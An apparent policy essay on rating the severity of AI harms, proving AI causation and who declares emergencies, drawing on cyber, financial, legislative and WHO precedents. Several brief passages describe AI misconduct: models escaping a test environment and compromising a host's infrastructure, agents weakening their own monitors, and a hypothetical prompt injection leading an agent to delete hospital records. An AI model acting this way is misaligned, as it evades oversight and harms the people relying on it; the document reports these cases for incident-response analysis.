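In spring 2025, cybercriminals attacked the British retailers Marks & Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op. The CMC put the cost at £270 million to £440 million and rated the attacks as category 2. It treated them as one event because one group claimed both, they happened close together and the methods were similar. It left out an attack on the department store Harrods because it knew too little about the cause and impact, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2*. That decision was reasonable, but it shows how missing information can lower a total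 and therefore a rating.

The CMC called the event "narrow and deep" because it did great damage to two companies and their partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* notes that the category could have been higher if disruption in the sector had been wider. The opposite happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike affected many businesses but cost each of them far less.

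An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025 was more expensive. It stopped production for weeks, affected more than 5,000 British organisations and cost about £1.9 billion (modelled range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion; Wells, 2025). The CMC rated it category 3. The company's factories abroad also stopped, but the CMC counts only losses in the UK.

Both estimates were uncertain, but not enough to affect the categories. NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025) gives the CMC's band as £1 billion to £5 billion, and the whole range for Jaguar Land Rover lies within it. The range for the retailers lies between £100 million and £1 billion. Wide bands let the CMC publish a rating before it knows the exact cost.

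Categories like these could also determine who gets paid. In *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, Leiserson (2025), of the Institute for Security and Technology, suggests that insurers could exclude category 5 events from their policies and that governments could use a category to trigger aid. He contrasts this with a US cyberattack recovery fund, which requires officials to assess whether other resources are enough to respond. The government has never spent the money, partly because the criteria are so difficult to assess. The OECD's definition of an AI disaster has a similar weakness, because it depends on whether a society can cope using its own resources.

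### Adding related incidents together

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major IT incidents. A regulation that the European Commission adopted in 2024 sets out the detailed criteria.

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of financial counterparts; more than 10% of a normal day's transactions by number or value; or any client or counterpart the firm considers especially important |
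| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a service that supports critical functions |
| Geographical spread | Effects in at least two member states |
| Data | Damage to data that harms the firm's business or its ability to follow the rules; or malicious access that may lead to data losses |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

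Under DORA, an incident is major only if it affects critical services and meets one of two further conditions. Either an intruder has gained access that may lead to data losses, or the incident passes at least two of the other thresholds. The critical services requirement excludes incidents that affect only trivial services, and having two alternative conditions allows for different kinds of damage.

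Giving the client threshold as both a share and a number makes it fairer to firms of different sizes. A bank with 3,000 customers could never reach 100,000, but it passes 10% when an incident affects 301 of them. At a bank with 20 million customers, 10% would be 2 million people, which is far too high a threshold.

Firms must also count recurring smaller incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Most firms must check for such incidents every month.

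For example, suppose a bank's AI fraud filter wrongly freezes the accounts of 6% of its customers for an hour in March, costing the bank €60,000. In June the same fault affects a different 6% and costs another €60,000. Neither incident passes any threshold on its own, but together they affect 12% of customers and cost €120,000, so they pass two thresholds and the bank must report a major incident.

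A similar rule would suit AI systems, where one flaw can cause the same error in many places, but an authority for AI harm would have to add up incidents across all the users of a model. Under DORA, each firm adds up only its own incidents, so if ten banks bought the same faulty filter and each had one small failure, none would have to report. The authority would also have to decide whether a model still counts as the same root cause after its developer updates it.

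DORA's thresholds are low because passing one leads only to a report. An authority whose declaration could shut down a widely used system would have good reason to set a much higher threshold.

### Where the numbers come from

California halved the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk in an AI bill within two months. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), gave the threshold as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. By September, the committee's new analysis gave the figure as 50.

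The September analysis lists the main changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns about the bill, but the casualty figure is not among them. Its absence is odd because most of the listed changes narrowed the bill, whereas lowering the casualty figure widened it. The reason for choosing 50 therefore remains unclear.

A change in wording may matter more than the change in the number. In July the harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but by September only "single incident" remained. Suppose an AI agent extorted money from thirty hospitals over several months and two patients died at each. A prosecutor could have counted the 60 deaths together as one scheme under the July wording, but the final wording lets the developer argue that there were thirty incidents, each far below the threshold.

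Countries set different thresholds even in industries with long experience of measuring risk. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares how the US, France and the UK limit the risk of reactor failure. The US requires operators to keep it below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and France has a stricter limit. The UK relies less on numbers and asks operators to show that reducing the risk any further would be disproportionately expensive. The three countries have access to the same nuclear science but have chosen to accept different levels of risk.

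AI companies also set severity thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. The April 2025 version defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An accident that killed 60 people would exceed California's casualty threshold for a catastrophe but fall far below OpenAI's for severe harm. The definitions have different purposes, since OpenAI uses its own to decide which capabilities need safeguards, not to classify past events. Still, an official who took the word "severe" from one document and a number from another could cause a lot of confusion. A company can also change its definition without a legislature's approval.

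A threshold that joins casualties and money with "or" implies an exchange rate between them. SB 53 treats 50 casualties and $1 billion as equally catastrophic, or $20 million per casualty. At the July figure of 100 casualties, the rate was $10 million. If OpenAI's "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" mean 2,000 people and $200 billion, the rate is $100 million. The drafters may not have intended to put a price on a casualty, but anyone setting such a threshold should calculate the rate and consider whether it is defensible.

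### Combining different kinds of harm

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). It uses ten categories of harm, based on a taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Five are mostly material: physical harm to people, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are differential treatment of groups, violations of human or civil rights, invasions of privacy, harm to democratic norms, and toxic or malicious content.

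In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) uses a language model to score incidents. The model first summarises the reports on an incident and identifies the harms, then rates the severity of each harm in a separate step. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original reports had contributed to mistakes. His spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents may have a rating one or two points away from a human's.

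Mylius does not claim that a given level is equally bad in every category, so a 3 for privacy is not necessarily as bad as a 3 for physical harm. This doesn't matter to researchers who study one category at a time, but an authority that has to give the whole event a single level needs a rule for combining the scores.

In a hypothetical case, a government uses an AI system to decide who receives disability benefits, and a fault stops payments to thousands of people who are entitled to them. Some fall into debt, some become ill, and the fault mainly affects one ethnic group. The event scores 3 in each of four categories: physical harm, financial loss, differential treatment and civil rights. The table compares it with three other hypothetical events, counting a category with no harm as zero.

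| Event | Scores | Highest category wins | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits fault | 3 in four categories | 3 | 12 |
| Warehouse fire | 3 for property only | 3 | 3 |
| Mass poisoning | 5 for physical harm only | 5 | 5 |
| Minor glitch | 1 in all ten categories | 1 | 10 |

If the highest-scoring category sets an event's severity, the benefits fault gets the same rating as a warehouse fire that hurt nobody, because the other three kinds of harm add nothing. Under this rule, a single score that is too high can also raise the whole event's rating, while one that is too low often makes no difference.

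Summing the scores produces worse results. The benefits fault scores more than twice as high as a mass poisoning, and even the minor glitch scores twice as high. The sum also depends on how narrow the categories are. Stopping a disabled person's payments is both a financial loss and a violation of rights, so one wrong decision counts twice. If CSET had used five broad categories, the same event might have scored 6.

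Adding level numbers is unreliable on scales like INES. If each level is ten times worse than the one below, adding the numbers amounts to multiplying the harms. To add the harms, assessors first have to convert the levels back into amounts. Four equal harms at level 3 then come to 3 + log₁₀ 4, or about 3.6. They would reach level 4 only if each level were no more than four times worse than the last. When levels are widely spaced, the highest category's level is therefore a good approximation of the overall level, provided that the categories are comparable.

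Some organisations use a mixed rule. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, can judge that malicious activity deserves attention on a single criterion if the impact is direct and significant. Otherwise, several weaker indicators together can be enough. An AI scale could similarly start from the highest level reached in any category and go up one level if at least three categories reach it through distinct harms. The benefits fault might then become a 4, provided assessors did not count the lost payments twice. The poisoning would stay above it at 5, and the glitch would rise only to 2.

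### Harm that is hard to count

A common objection to severity scales is that they favour harm that is easy to count. A scale based on financial loss and the number of organisations affected gives little weight to injuries. For example, Computer Weekly reported that the CMC rated the ransomware attack on Synnovis, a laboratory company that tests blood for London hospitals, as category 2, with an estimated economic impact of £100 million to £1 billion and less than 0.1% of the population affected. According to the security company Trend Micro, the attack also left at least two patients with long-term or permanent damage to their health.

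The problem is likely to be worse for AI, since several of the harms people worry about most, such as discrimination and damage to democracy, have no natural unit of measurement. In Mylius's spot checks, the ratings differed from human judgement more often in the qualitative categories. Authorities may therefore be tempted to rely on figures for deaths and money, which are easier to defend.

An authority could adjust the count when victims are especially vulnerable. It could count each injured child or hospital patient twice, for example, so that 30 injured children would pass a threshold of 50. This would help with groups that suffer more from the same error or are less able to avoid it. But someone has to choose the groups and the multiplier, and those choices are as open to dispute as the threshold. The adjustment also can't help with harm to democratic norms, because there is no count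 to multiply.

Another option is a qualitative override, which lets officials assign a higher level on stated grounds even if the numbers fall short. DORA has a similar rule, under which malicious access to a critical service can make an incident major with no minimum number of clients or euros. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also looks beyond cost. Its most serious category covers attacks that lead to "severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life", as ITPro's *NCSC unveils new cyber attack classification system* reported. The NCSC's six categories run from 1, the worst, to 6, as the Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure* shows, while the CMC numbers its categories in the opposite direction. A "category 2" attack is therefore highly significant on the NCSC scale but near the bottom of the CMC's.

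Overrides make a scale less predictable, since two careful officials may disagree about what counts as a severe social consequence. This is a real drawback, especially if companies face penalties at a given level. Overrides still seem worthwhile if they can only raise a rating, by at most one level, and if officials have to publish their reasons. Officials could then give more weight to two permanently injured patients without having to make up a monetary value for their injuries.

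## How to show that AI caused the harm

A severity rating records how much harm occurred, but an authority also has to establish what caused it. If overdoses doubled in hospitals that use an AI prescribing tool, officials could count the injured patients within days but still need months to find out whether the tool caused the increase. Current monitoring offers little help. Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that it lacks any "notion of causality" (Business Standard, 2026).

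### Three causal roles

An AI system can act on its own, a person can use it as a tool, or it can be one contributor among several. In July 2026, OpenAI's models acted on their own when they escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*). A terrorist who gets a chatbot's help with a weapon is using it as a tool. If a tired doctor accepts an AI system's misreading of a scan, both the doctor and the system contribute to any resulting harm.

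The AI's role matters because it affects what would stop the harm. Pausing a model may be the only way to stop it from acting on its own. If a criminal is using the model, he may just switch to another if it is paused, and an arrest would do more good. In the hospital, a second doctor's opinion might prevent most of the errors with far less disruption than removing the system.

At NIST's workshop in May 2026, NIST officials Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed a simpler division in *AI Incident Management*, between attacks on AI systems, where AI is the "object", and harm due to misuse or malfunction, where AI is the "subject". This is a sensible way to divide work between security and safety teams. But it puts a chatbot that helps make a bioweapon in the same category as one that encourages a user's delusions, and an authority would need to treat these two cases differently.

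One event can also involve several roles. Suppose an attacker hides commands in a web page, an AI agent follows them and deletes a hospital's records, and the hospital has no backups. The agent was first the attacker's target and then the attacker's tool, and the missing backups made the damage permanent. An authority that had to choose a single role would lose information it needs to prevent a repeat.

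### Tests of causation

The most familiar legal test of causation is the but-for test, under which something caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) adopts this test for serious incidents. Under the draft, an AI system's failure counts as a cause if people would have escaped the harm "in its concrete form" had the system worked properly. The phrase "concrete form" probably covers harm that an error only hastened. If an AI tool overlooks a tumour and the patient dies five years earlier than she would have with treatment, the error would count as a cause even though she would have died eventually.

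The but-for test works badly when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose two AI systems at a waterworks each release enough chlorine to poison a town. If either system had worked correctly, the other would still have poisoned the town, so neither system's error passes the test.

A material contribution test avoids this result by requiring only that the AI system added more than trivially to the harm. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, used this test in 1956 in a case about a foundry worker whose lungs had been damaged by dust from two sources. His employer was at fault for only one source, but the court held the employer liable because dust from that source had contributed materially to the disease. California's SB 53 uses the similar phrase "materially contribute". The test's main weakness is that people can disagree about how much contribution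 is enough.

| Hypothetical case | But-for test | Material contribution |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tool misreads a scan, and a doctor who would have read it correctly relies on it | Passes | Passes |
| Two AI systems each release enough chlorine to poison a town | Neither passes | Both pass |
| A chatbot gives a bomber instructions that he would have found online within an hour | Probably fails | Arguable |
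| An AI agent writes 5% of the code for a cyberattack that a gang could have finished by hand | Probably fails | Depends on the minimum |

The EU's definition covers harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly." The Commission's draft includes cases where a human decision comes between the system and the harm. In one of its examples, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining candidates.

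The draft also limits these chains to incidents that occur while the system is being used for its intended purpose or in a reasonably foreseeable misuse, and that do not result from users' unexpected errors. If a diagnostic tool is usually right, a provider would have a weak argument that a doctor's failure to check its diagnosis was unexpected, because people predictably stop checking such tools.

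Article 73 of the EU AI Act uses "reasonable likelihood" as the standard of evidence for reporting. This standard includes cases that nobody has proved yet, which suits a duty to report. The Commission's draft is confusing because it seems to treat "reasonably likely" and "more probable" as equivalent. A 30% chance that a tool killed someone might well be a reasonable likelihood, but it is not more probable than not.

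### The attributable fraction

Some harm is invisible in individual cases and appears only in totals. Suppose that each year 100 in every million people who do not use a certain chatbot go into hospital with psychosis, compared with 130 in every million of its 10 million users. The relative risk (RR) is the rate among users divided by the rate among non-users, which is 1.3. The attributable fraction, the share of users' cases that would not have happened without the chatbot, is

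(RR − 1)/RR = 0.3/1.3 ≈ 0.23.

There are 1,300 cases among the users, when 1,000 would be normal. If the two groups are comparable in other ways, the chatbot accounts for about 300 extra cases.

With no other information about a patient, the chance that the chatbot caused that patient's harm is about 23%. All 1,300 patients could therefore lose in a court that requires a cause to be more likely than not, even though the chatbot harmed about 300 of them. The chance exceeds 50% only if the relative risk is above 2. An authority that insisted on proof for each person would count no victims. But a declaration does not have to name the victims, so it can be based on the total number harmed.

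The excess of 300 cases is a net figure. If the chatbot caused 500 cases and prevented 200 by persuading people to see a doctor, the excess would still be 300. The number of people harmed may therefore be higher than the excess.

Chance is unlikely to explain an excess this large. If the normal number is 1,000, random variation would usually move it by about 30 in either direction, and an excess of 300 is roughly ten times that. With only 100,000 users, however, the same rates would produce 13 cases when 10 were expected, and chance alone would produce 13 or more about one time in five. A small country could therefore have a real problem that it cannot detect in its own data.

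Confounding is a more serious problem. It occurs when something else that differs between the groups affects the outcome. Suppose that people with a history of mental illness have a rate of 550 per million and everyone else has a rate of 50 per million, whether or not they use the chatbot. If 10% of non-users have such a history, their overall rate is 100 per million. If 16% of users do, perhaps because unwell people are lonelier and talk to chatbots more, the users' overall rate is 130 per million. The chatbot would then have caused none of the 300 extra cases.

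| Users with a history of mental illness | Expected rate without the chatbot | Extra cases due to the chatbot | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 per million | 300 | 0.23 |
| 14% | 120 per million | 100 | 0.08 |
| 16% | 130 per million | 0 | 0 |

Confounding can also hide harm. If users were healthier than non-users and would otherwise have had only 80 cases per million, the chatbot would account for 500 extra cases.

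Investigators can partly account for users' prior health by comparing users who have a history of mental illness with non-users who also have one. They can also check whether admissions rose in each country soon after the developer released a new version there, and fell after the developer withdrew it. If so, prior health would be a much less convincing explanation.

All of this requires a comparison group. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate gives no rate for similar people who do not use ChatGPT, so nobody can calculate an attributable fraction from it. Better data on deployed systems would help. NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring after three workshops and a literature review.

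### How sure an authority must be

An authority can declare before it is certain, and a simple formula gives the minimum probability. Let p be the probability that AI is causing the harm, C the cost of a false declaration, and L the loss that a correct one avoids. Declaring has an expected benefit of pL and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that

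p > C/(C + L).

Suppose a false declaration would cost $2 billion, mostly because businesses would stop using a harmless system. A correct one would avoid $18 billion in losses. The expected benefit of declaring then exceeds the expected cost if the probability that AI caused the harm is above 2/(2 + 18), or 10%. At 10%, both are $1.8 billion.

The threshold is 50% only if C and L are equal. An official who refuses to act until AI is "more likely than not" the cause therefore treats a false declaration as if it were as harmful as a missed one. A 50% threshold may be right for a declaration that closes a whole industry, but it is too strict for one that only warns hospitals to double-check doses.

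The probability in the formula is easy to confuse with the attributable fraction. In the chatbot example, an authority might be 95% sure that the chatbot was causing extra cases, while the chance that it caused any particular case was 23%. A declaration about the whole harm would use the 95% figure.

L is also easy to overstate because it includes only the losses that a declaration would prevent. If most of the damage is already done and a declaration would prevent only $2 billion in losses, the threshold in the example rises from 10% to 50%.

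The formula omits the credibility lost after a false alarm, which may lead people to ignore the next warning even if it is correct. Nobody can measure this loss precisely, but omitting it treats it as zero. If it is worth $4 billion, C becomes $6 billion and the threshold rises to 25%.

The formula also leaves out the value of waiting for evidence. Suppose p is 20%, twice the original threshold, and the developer's logs will show within two days whether AI caused the harm. Declaring now has an expected net benefit of 0.2 × $18 billion − 0.8 × $2 billion, or $2 billion. If the delay would cost $500 million of the avoidable loss, waiting has an expected benefit of 0.2 × $17.5 billion, or $3.5 billion, because the authority would declare only if the logs showed that AI was the cause. Waiting is better unless the delay would cost more than $8 billion, which is possible in a fast-spreading cyberattack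 but almost certainly not in a case involving a biased hiring tool.

Finally, C and L are themselves guesses, and the losses they represent fall on different people. A company loses money from a false declaration, while patients may die because of a missed one. An authority should publish the values it used so that others can check them. It could also state its confidence separately from the severity level, as famine analysts do when they grade their evidence.

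### Who holds the evidence

The developer usually holds the best evidence about a model, but not all of it. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six records that investigators need to reconstruct an AI agent's actions:

- the prompt and its context;
- the tools available to the agent;
- a log of its actions and decisions;
- a record of who gave it authority;
- its outputs and where they went;
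- a snapshot of its configuration.

Several companies may each have some of the evidence. A hospital might keep the doctor's prompt, a software supplier the agent's settings, and the developer the exact version of the model.

NIST's report on its May 2026 workshop identifies the same problem. According to ExecutiveGov, it says that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other suppliers may control the technical records, and that how governments and businesses buy AI can limit their access to those records during an incident. Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, notification clauses and commitments to provide evidence. These terms would help customers, but not people injured by someone else's AI system, because they have no contract to rely on.

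Sometimes nobody recorded what the AI system did. In NIST's workshop abstracts, *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike describes AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, another security company, warns that forensics fail without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident, presumably meaning a record of everything needed to run the system again under the same conditions. Both companies sell security services, so the speakers have an interest in stressing the gaps. But Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University similarly complains that documentation of AI incidents relies on second-hand accounts and includes too little about the systems involved.

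Even complete records may not show whether the AI caused the harm, because an AI system can respond differently to the same input. ExecutiveGov reports that the workshop identified this as an obstacle to reproducing incidents. Investigators can partly overcome it by running the system many times. If a prescribing tool recommends a fatal dose once in every 100 attempts on average, there is about a 90% chance that ten attempts will all look safe. Investigators would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the error. A developer's statement that its engineers "could not reproduce the problem" therefore means little unless the developer also says how many times they tried.

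Repeated runs can also show whether an update was responsible. If the old version recommended the fatal dose in 1 of 10,000 attempts and the new version did so in 100 of 10,000, the update is a likely cause. But investigators can make this comparison only if the developer has kept the old version and its settings.

The European Commission's draft guidance is meant to protect such evidence. It lists changes that a provider may have to report to the authorities before making them, such as updating the software components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools or modifying log files. This protects evidence only after a provider knows about an incident, and providers can take a long time to find out.

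*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, gives examples of these delays. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. In each case, a victim that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had no logs of the incident left to examine.

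The same article recommends treating an agent's account of its own actions as a claim, not as evidence, because agents have weakened their own monitors. Logs from the systems the agent accessed are more reliable if the agent could not edit them. These logs often belong to the victim, so an authority that suspects AI involvement should immediately ask the victim to preserve them.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants pointed to a tension between preserving prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. A log of conversations about suicide, for example, would be valuable evidence but also among the most private data a company could hold. NIST plans to examine how logging should change.

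Authorities can also collect evidence from more people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on US aviation, where one study estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Investigators of AI incidents may need a similar range of witnesses, since patients or employees could notice effects that no log records. Wei and Heim also warn that the threat of fines can deter voluntary reports. To learn the cause, authorities may therefore need a confidential reporting channel separate from enforcement.

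### Several systems and no single cause

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the EU's draft guidance for assuming that one AI system causes one incident. It argues that some of the most serious risks come from interactions between systems. It points to Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit coordination. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to each other and shares briefly lost nearly a trillion dollars in value. The paper calls for the guidance to cover interactions between systems and harm that accumulates over many occurrences.

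The criticism is partly right. A but-for test does not require a single cause, since a harm can have several necessary causes, and the draft's own examples involve both a system and a person. But the Act's definition refers to an incident or malfunctioning of "an AI system", whereas the OECD's definition, which the draft quotes in a footnote, covers "one or more AI systems". The draft describes a malfunction as a system failing to perform as intended. Each fuel-pricing algorithm may have worked as its owner intended, in which case the harm came from the combination and there was no faulty system to report.

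Some of the critics' examples would remain outside Article 73 even with better guidance, because the Act limits that reporting duty to high-risk systems and guidance cannot extend it. Fuel pricing and share trading are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The critics also cite a cyberattack in which a state-linked group split its plan into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude, but the draft guidance leaves incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models to a separate reporting duty.

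When several AI systems interact, investigators can look for the cause of a harm by running a simulation with different systems removed. If removing either of two systems prevents the harm, both were necessary, but if the harm disappears only when both are removed, each was sufficient without the other. This is difficult in practice because investigators would need access to every company's system and might have to run many simulations. Testing every combination of five systems takes 32 runs, and ten systems take 1,024, before investigators repeat any to allow for random outputs.

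An authority may need to find only that the interaction of several named systems caused the harm, without deciding how much each contributed. Courts would still have to divide the blame if victims sued, but an official can warn the public or ask the operators to disconnect their systems from each other before a court rules.

### Acting on suspicion

The main reasons to act on suspected AI involvement are that waiting for proof may take too long and that the companies involved may control the evidence. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. Requiring proof would also reward companies that keep poor records, because their responsibility would be harder to prove. An authority could reduce that incentive by presuming that a system caused the harm if its developer destroyed logs it was required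 to keep.

One argument against acting is that AI is so common that investigators will find it near almost any large accident, which makes its presence alone very weak evidence. If 80% of hospitals use AI scheduling software, about 80% of hospital fires will happen in hospitals that use it, even if the software has never caused one. Blaming AI too early could also delay the search for the real cause, such as a contaminated batch of medicine.

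Poor evidence can lead authorities to do too much as well as too little. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that when nobody can observe why an AI system made its decisions, responders may not understand the scope of an incident and may suspend entire systems unnecessarily. A mistaken suspension can also injure people, such as patients who depend on a diagnostic tool that an authority switches off.

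These objections apply much more strongly to a long shutdown than to an order to preserve logs, which costs little if the suspicion is wrong and may be useless if it comes late. By the formula, an order that cost $10 million and prevented $1 billion in losses would be worthwhile if the suspicion had about a 1% chance of being right. A warning to users requires somewhat more evidence, and a suspension requires more still. In each case, the official statement should describe AI involvement as suspected until investigators have ruled out the main alternatives, so that a later correction does not look like a cover-up.

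## Who decides, and by what steps

Someone needs the authority to declare a harm severe or catastrophic, even when officials already know how severe it is and what caused it. The WHO's Director-General declares health emergencies after consulting experts. In a famine, experts classify the crisis, but governments and UN officials make any declaration. The US Treasury Secretary personally certifies acts of terrorism, and no court can review the decision. These procedures offer different models for AI harm, but any existing AI body would need new powers or new sources of evidence to copy one of them.

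### How an outbreak reaches the WHO

A national government usually starts the process. Under the International Health Regulations, it must notify the WHO of even one case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events, officials use four questions, which the WHO sets out as a flow chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
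- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Could it easily spread to other countries?
- Could it easily lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Officials must always apply the questions to certain diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola. In 2024, WHO member states agreed to add clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause to this list, as the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows. COVID-19 first appeared as such a cluster.

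Politicians can influence even this early step. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* requires the office that contacts the WHO to seek sign-off from the health department. But the office may discuss a strongly suspected case with the WHO before a laboratory has confirmed it.

The WHO can also follow up on information from other sources, and it offers to help the government assess the event. If the government refuses and the risk is great enough, the WHO "should" tell other countries what it knows, according to the amended Regulations, which replaced theword "may" in the earlier text.

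A similar test for AI would need different questions. People in dozens of countries use the leading models, so the answer to the question about international spread would almost always be yes. Any unusual AI event would then pass the test, and the authority could receive thousands of trivial notices. One solution would be to ask whether the harm is likely to occur in other countries, rather than whether the product is sold there.

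### The Director-General's decision

The Director-General of the World Health Organization decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern. To qualify, the event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

The WHO Director-General first consults the country where the event is happening. If they agree that it is an emergency, the Director-General can declare one and then ask an Emergency Committee of outside experts what measures to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General must hear the committee's views before deciding. The affected government can therefore delay the decision but cannot veto it.

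The Director-General chooses the committee's members from a list of experts. At least one member should be nominated by an affected country, although the Regulations do not strictly require it. Affected governments may present their case to the committee but may not ask it to postpone its meeting. The Director-General must publish his decision together with the committee's membership and views.

The committee only advises, as the 2022 mpox outbreak showed. Mpox, then called monkeypox, is a viral disease that had occurred mostly in West and Central Africa before it spread widely in Europe and the Americas that year. The Director-General recalled in a press statement (WHO, 2022) that members expressed differing views when the committee first met on 23 June. No declaration followed that meeting.

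The committee met again on 21 July, by which time 72 countries had reported 14,533 cases and five deaths. Fifteen of its 16 members took part in the seven-hour meeting. Kupferschmidt reported in *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* that nine opposed a declaration and six supported one. Two days later, the Director-General declared an emergency anyway.

The committee's report, which the WHO (2022) published with the decision, gives both sides' arguments but no vote count. Supporters argued that the outbreak met every part of the definition and that the true number of cases was probably higher. They also wanted to use every available tool because the community most affected outside Africa had also suffered early in the HIV epidemic. Opponents replied that the disease was rarely severe, that cases were levelling off in some countries, and that the WHO's own risk assessment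 had not changed since June.

Opponents also feared that a declaration would stigmatise gay and bisexual men, especially where homosexuality is a crime, and would increase demand for vaccines that health services needed to use sparingly. These concerns are reasonable, but they are about the effects of a declaration, not the event that the definition describes. If a committee judges the event and the effects of declaring it together, the public may not know whether its members doubted the danger or only the wisdom of announcing it.

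The WHO said the Director-General had not rejected the committee's advice, because the members had not reached a consensus and so had given no advice. This is technically correct but not very reassuring, since most members opposed the decision. Kupferschmidt quotes a comment that the declaration can work as a call to action only if governments trust that the process is the same each time. However, a rule that bound the Director-General to the majority would have left nobody clearly responsible for the outcome.

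### Declaring before the experts meet

In May 2026, after an Ebola outbreak spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to Uganda, the Director-General used the faster route. He consulted both countries' health ministers and declared an emergency on 17 May. According to the WHO (2026), this was the first time a Director-General had declared one before convening a committee.

His reasons, published in the WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), address each part of the definition. Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, but there were 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the confirmed cases indicated. There was no approved vaccine or treatment for this species of the virus. Three days later, there were almost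 600 suspected cases.

The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). The WHO issued formal recommendations on 22 May. Declaring the emergency before the committee met saved at least two days, but it probably made disagreement harder, because finding no emergency would have embarrassed the WHO in the middle of an outbreak.

The WHO corrected its statement on the day it was published. The original included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, but a further test was negative. The WHO replaced the sentence and left a note showing the old wording. Because the WHO had published its reasons, anyone could see that the declaration did not depend on that case. An authority that declared an AI emergency in its first days would need to be equally open about its evidence, because some of it would almost certainly turn out to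 be wrong.

### The pandemic emergency level

The 2024 amendments also created a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". They entered into force in September 2025, according to the WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*. The Director-General must first find that there is an international health emergency and then decide whether it meets four further conditions:

- the disease is spreading widely to and within several countries;
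- it is overwhelming their health systems;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption;
- it requires rapid international action involving the whole of government and society.

A high risk is enough to meet the first three conditions, so he does not have to wait for hospitals to fill up. He found that the 2026 Ebola outbreak did not qualify.

The condition about health systems resembles the OECD's definition of an AI disaster, which depends on whether a society can cope. That definition requires a serious incident to have already occurred, but the WHO can act on a forecast.

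The higher level seems mainly a stronger warning, because the articles on recommendations and access to medical supplies apply to any international health emergency. In the World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the member states also asked the Director-General to develop a risk assessment approach to inform both decisions. This was sensible, since careful people could easily disagree about what counts as a "high risk" of "substantial" disruption.

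The WHO must reconsider its response regularly because its temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. He ends the emergency when the event no longer meets the definition, after again seeking the committee's views. Affected countries can propose that he do so. He declared a second mpox emergency on 14 August 2024, the day the mpox committee first met. The committee met four more times before he ended the emergency on 5 September 2025, according to the WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*.

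### How experts classify a famine

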